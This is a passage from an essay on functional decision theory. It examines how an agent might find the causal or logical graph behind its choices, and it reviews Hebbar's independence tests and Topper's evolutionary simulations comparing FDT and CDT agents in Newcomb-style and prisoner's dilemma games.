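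The reply also works for a predictor who checks whether Fiona has a gene for two-boxing. If the arrow ran from her output to the gene, learning about her parents' genes would not change her beliefs about her output. But if she learns that both parents had the gene, she should think it more likely that she has it too and will take both boxes. So the arrow must run from the gene to her output. The output node here has to mean the output of whichever function she has, since a gene cannot influence what a fixed function returns. If she cuts that arrow, she takes both boxes when the predictor checks the gene and one box when the predictor uses a simulation. Demski expected these verdicts from a functional decision theorist, and Fiona has reached them by a test. If she uses the forget-only version, she keeps the arrow and takes one box in both cases. Hebbar doesn't try to apply his procedure to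 the smoking lesion, which he finds "extremely confusing".

This improves on drawing the arrows by hand, but both tests rely on something that interferes with one variable and not the other. Such interference is common in ordinary causal systems but often absent from purely mathematical relations. Suppose that Fiona's twin runs a different program that provably returns the same output as hers. A loose wire can make the twin's body act differently from its program, but nothing can interfere with one program's mathematical output and not the other's. Fiona's beliefs about the two outputs therefore cannot determine the direction of the arrow. She cooperates only if she draws the arrow from her output to the twin's or treats the two outputs as one node.

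Hebbar's own *best-of-three* problem has a similar gap. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button, which costs $1 for every copy that presses, and the agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press. A CDT agent holds the other copies fixed and never imagines being the one whose press earns the $1,000, so she does not press. Fiona should press and collect $997, provided that her output node has an arrow to each of the three presses. But the output and the presses always agree, so they also fit a graph with a single chain:

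```
press 1 → press 2 → output node → press 3
```

With this graph, she controls only one press and, like the CDT agent, doesn't press the button. Hebbar uses the problem to argue for logical causation. Nobody would draw the chain for this problem, but the independences don't exclude it, because when variables always have the same value, learning one tells you the others.

A preference for simple models might help. *Can subjunctive dependence emerge from a simplicity prior?*, a question that Daniel C posted in 2024, points out that a model with purely physical variables has to store the same function once for each system that computes it. A model with a node for the function can store it once and connect it to each system. If agents favour shorter models, subjunctive dependence might arise by default. A simplicity prior would favour one shared node for exact copies, where Fiona learns least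 from independence. Its effect is less clear for a rough predictor, because describing the predictor's model of Fiona in terms of her function might take as much space as describing it separately.

Hebbar has another reason to worry less when two graphs fit the same beliefs, which is that the only part of causation he cares about is the rules of conditional independence. If those rules are all there is to causation, there is no further fact about which of Graph 1 and Graph 2 is correct when both fit. Yet taking both boxes costs Fiona $979,040 in expectation under Graph 1 and gains her $960 under Graph 2. Someone who holds this view must either find a richer set of variables or accept that her problem has no right answer.

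Even when the graph is unique, the procedure checks it only against the agent's beliefs. A causal decision theorist can find out from data that her beliefs about independence were mistaken. If Fiona believed for no good reason that digits of π influenced her decisions, she could end up with Graph 2 and take both boxes, and her graph would still pass step 1b.

### Learning from success

How much money an agent earns is one check on its graph from outside its beliefs. Kocurek's suggestion that artificial agents learn whichever graphs earn the most would use this check. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a competition in which the agents that earned the most multiplied, but he chose their graphs himself.

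In his prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 7 each and two defectors 4 each, while a lone defector receives 10 and a lone cooperator 1. The population of 10,000 starts evenly divided among unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors (who stand for CDT) and FDT agents. In each generation, each agent meets 100 randomly chosen opponents. Then 1% of the population is replaced through reproduction, which favors high earners, and 1% through death, which is more likely for low earners. Another 0.1% mutate at random.

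Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. An FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent who received the same signal will make the same choice. With these numbers, she cooperates when the signal indicates that her opponent follows FDT and defects otherwise. In the first generation she averages 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators.

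FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in further runs with random payoffs. When Topper started with defectors far in the majority, FDT still took over, but only because mutation kept producing new FDT agents. Without mutation, the defectors kept a majority of about nine to one. When the signal was 60% accurate or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to win at about 65%.

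In Topper's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the larger prize is 10,000, the smaller one is 1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent earns 9,910 on average and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that starting with only CDT agents did not change the outcome after 200 generations. With random prizes and a predictor whose accuracy varied between 50% and 100%, FDT quickly dominated three of the first six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time. Topper considers this problem equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, so his simulation also tests whether paying the driver is profitable.

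These results show that the dispositions FDT recommends can spread if agents can read one another moderately well, but not that the agents discovered whom or what their choices affect. Topper programmed FDT agents to treat their choices as linked to those of others with the same signal, and the links were real because he gave all FDT agents the same program. An agent with no theory, built to cooperate whenever the signal is "FDT", would have earned the same amount.

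Topper also had to decide which choices to link, and he was not fully satisfied with the result. An agent who receives a false signal defects even when the whole population follows FDT and she is certain that her opponent does. This happens because Topper linked agents who received the same signal, not agents who held the same beliefs. He says a more refined model would link agents by their beliefs.

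His third game shows how much a result can depend on what the modeller tells each type of agent. Players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, using numbers from 0 to 100. Initially, a third of them guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will guess as they do. CDT agents predict the guesses of the random players and the FDT agents but ignore other CDT agents. As a result, the CDT agents guess 23.68, while the FDT agents guess exactly two-thirds of the average, 21.05. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT once almost all of the random players have died out, because both remaining types then guess 0.

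But an agent who follows CDT can take account of people who reason as she does, even though she believes she cannot influence them. If the CDT agents had predicted one another correctly, both groups would have guessed 20, which would then have been two-thirds of the average, and neither would have had an advantage. Topper concedes that his CDT agents are "rather shallow". They lose because they lack a belief about other players that they could have held without any logical graph.

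A simulation could come closer to Kocurek's suggestion by giving FDT agents different graphs and letting the agents compete. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, agents with an arrow from their output to the prediction would earn about nine times as much as those without it, so graphs with that arrow would become more common. In a smoking lesion problem, agents who wrongly drew an arrow from their output to cancer would miss the pleasure of smoking and be no healthier, so graphs with that arrow would die out. But selection depends only on what agents do, so it would not distinguish a graph with the right arrows from any other graph that led to the same acts. The two graphs might lead to different acts in a problem that none of the agents' ancestors had faced.

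Topper, who also considers finding the graph FDT's main open problem, speculates that a neural network able to identify causal connections might learn to find logical ones too, including those between variables that depend on the same decision function. Training such a network by ordinary supervised learning would require examples with the correct arrows already marked.
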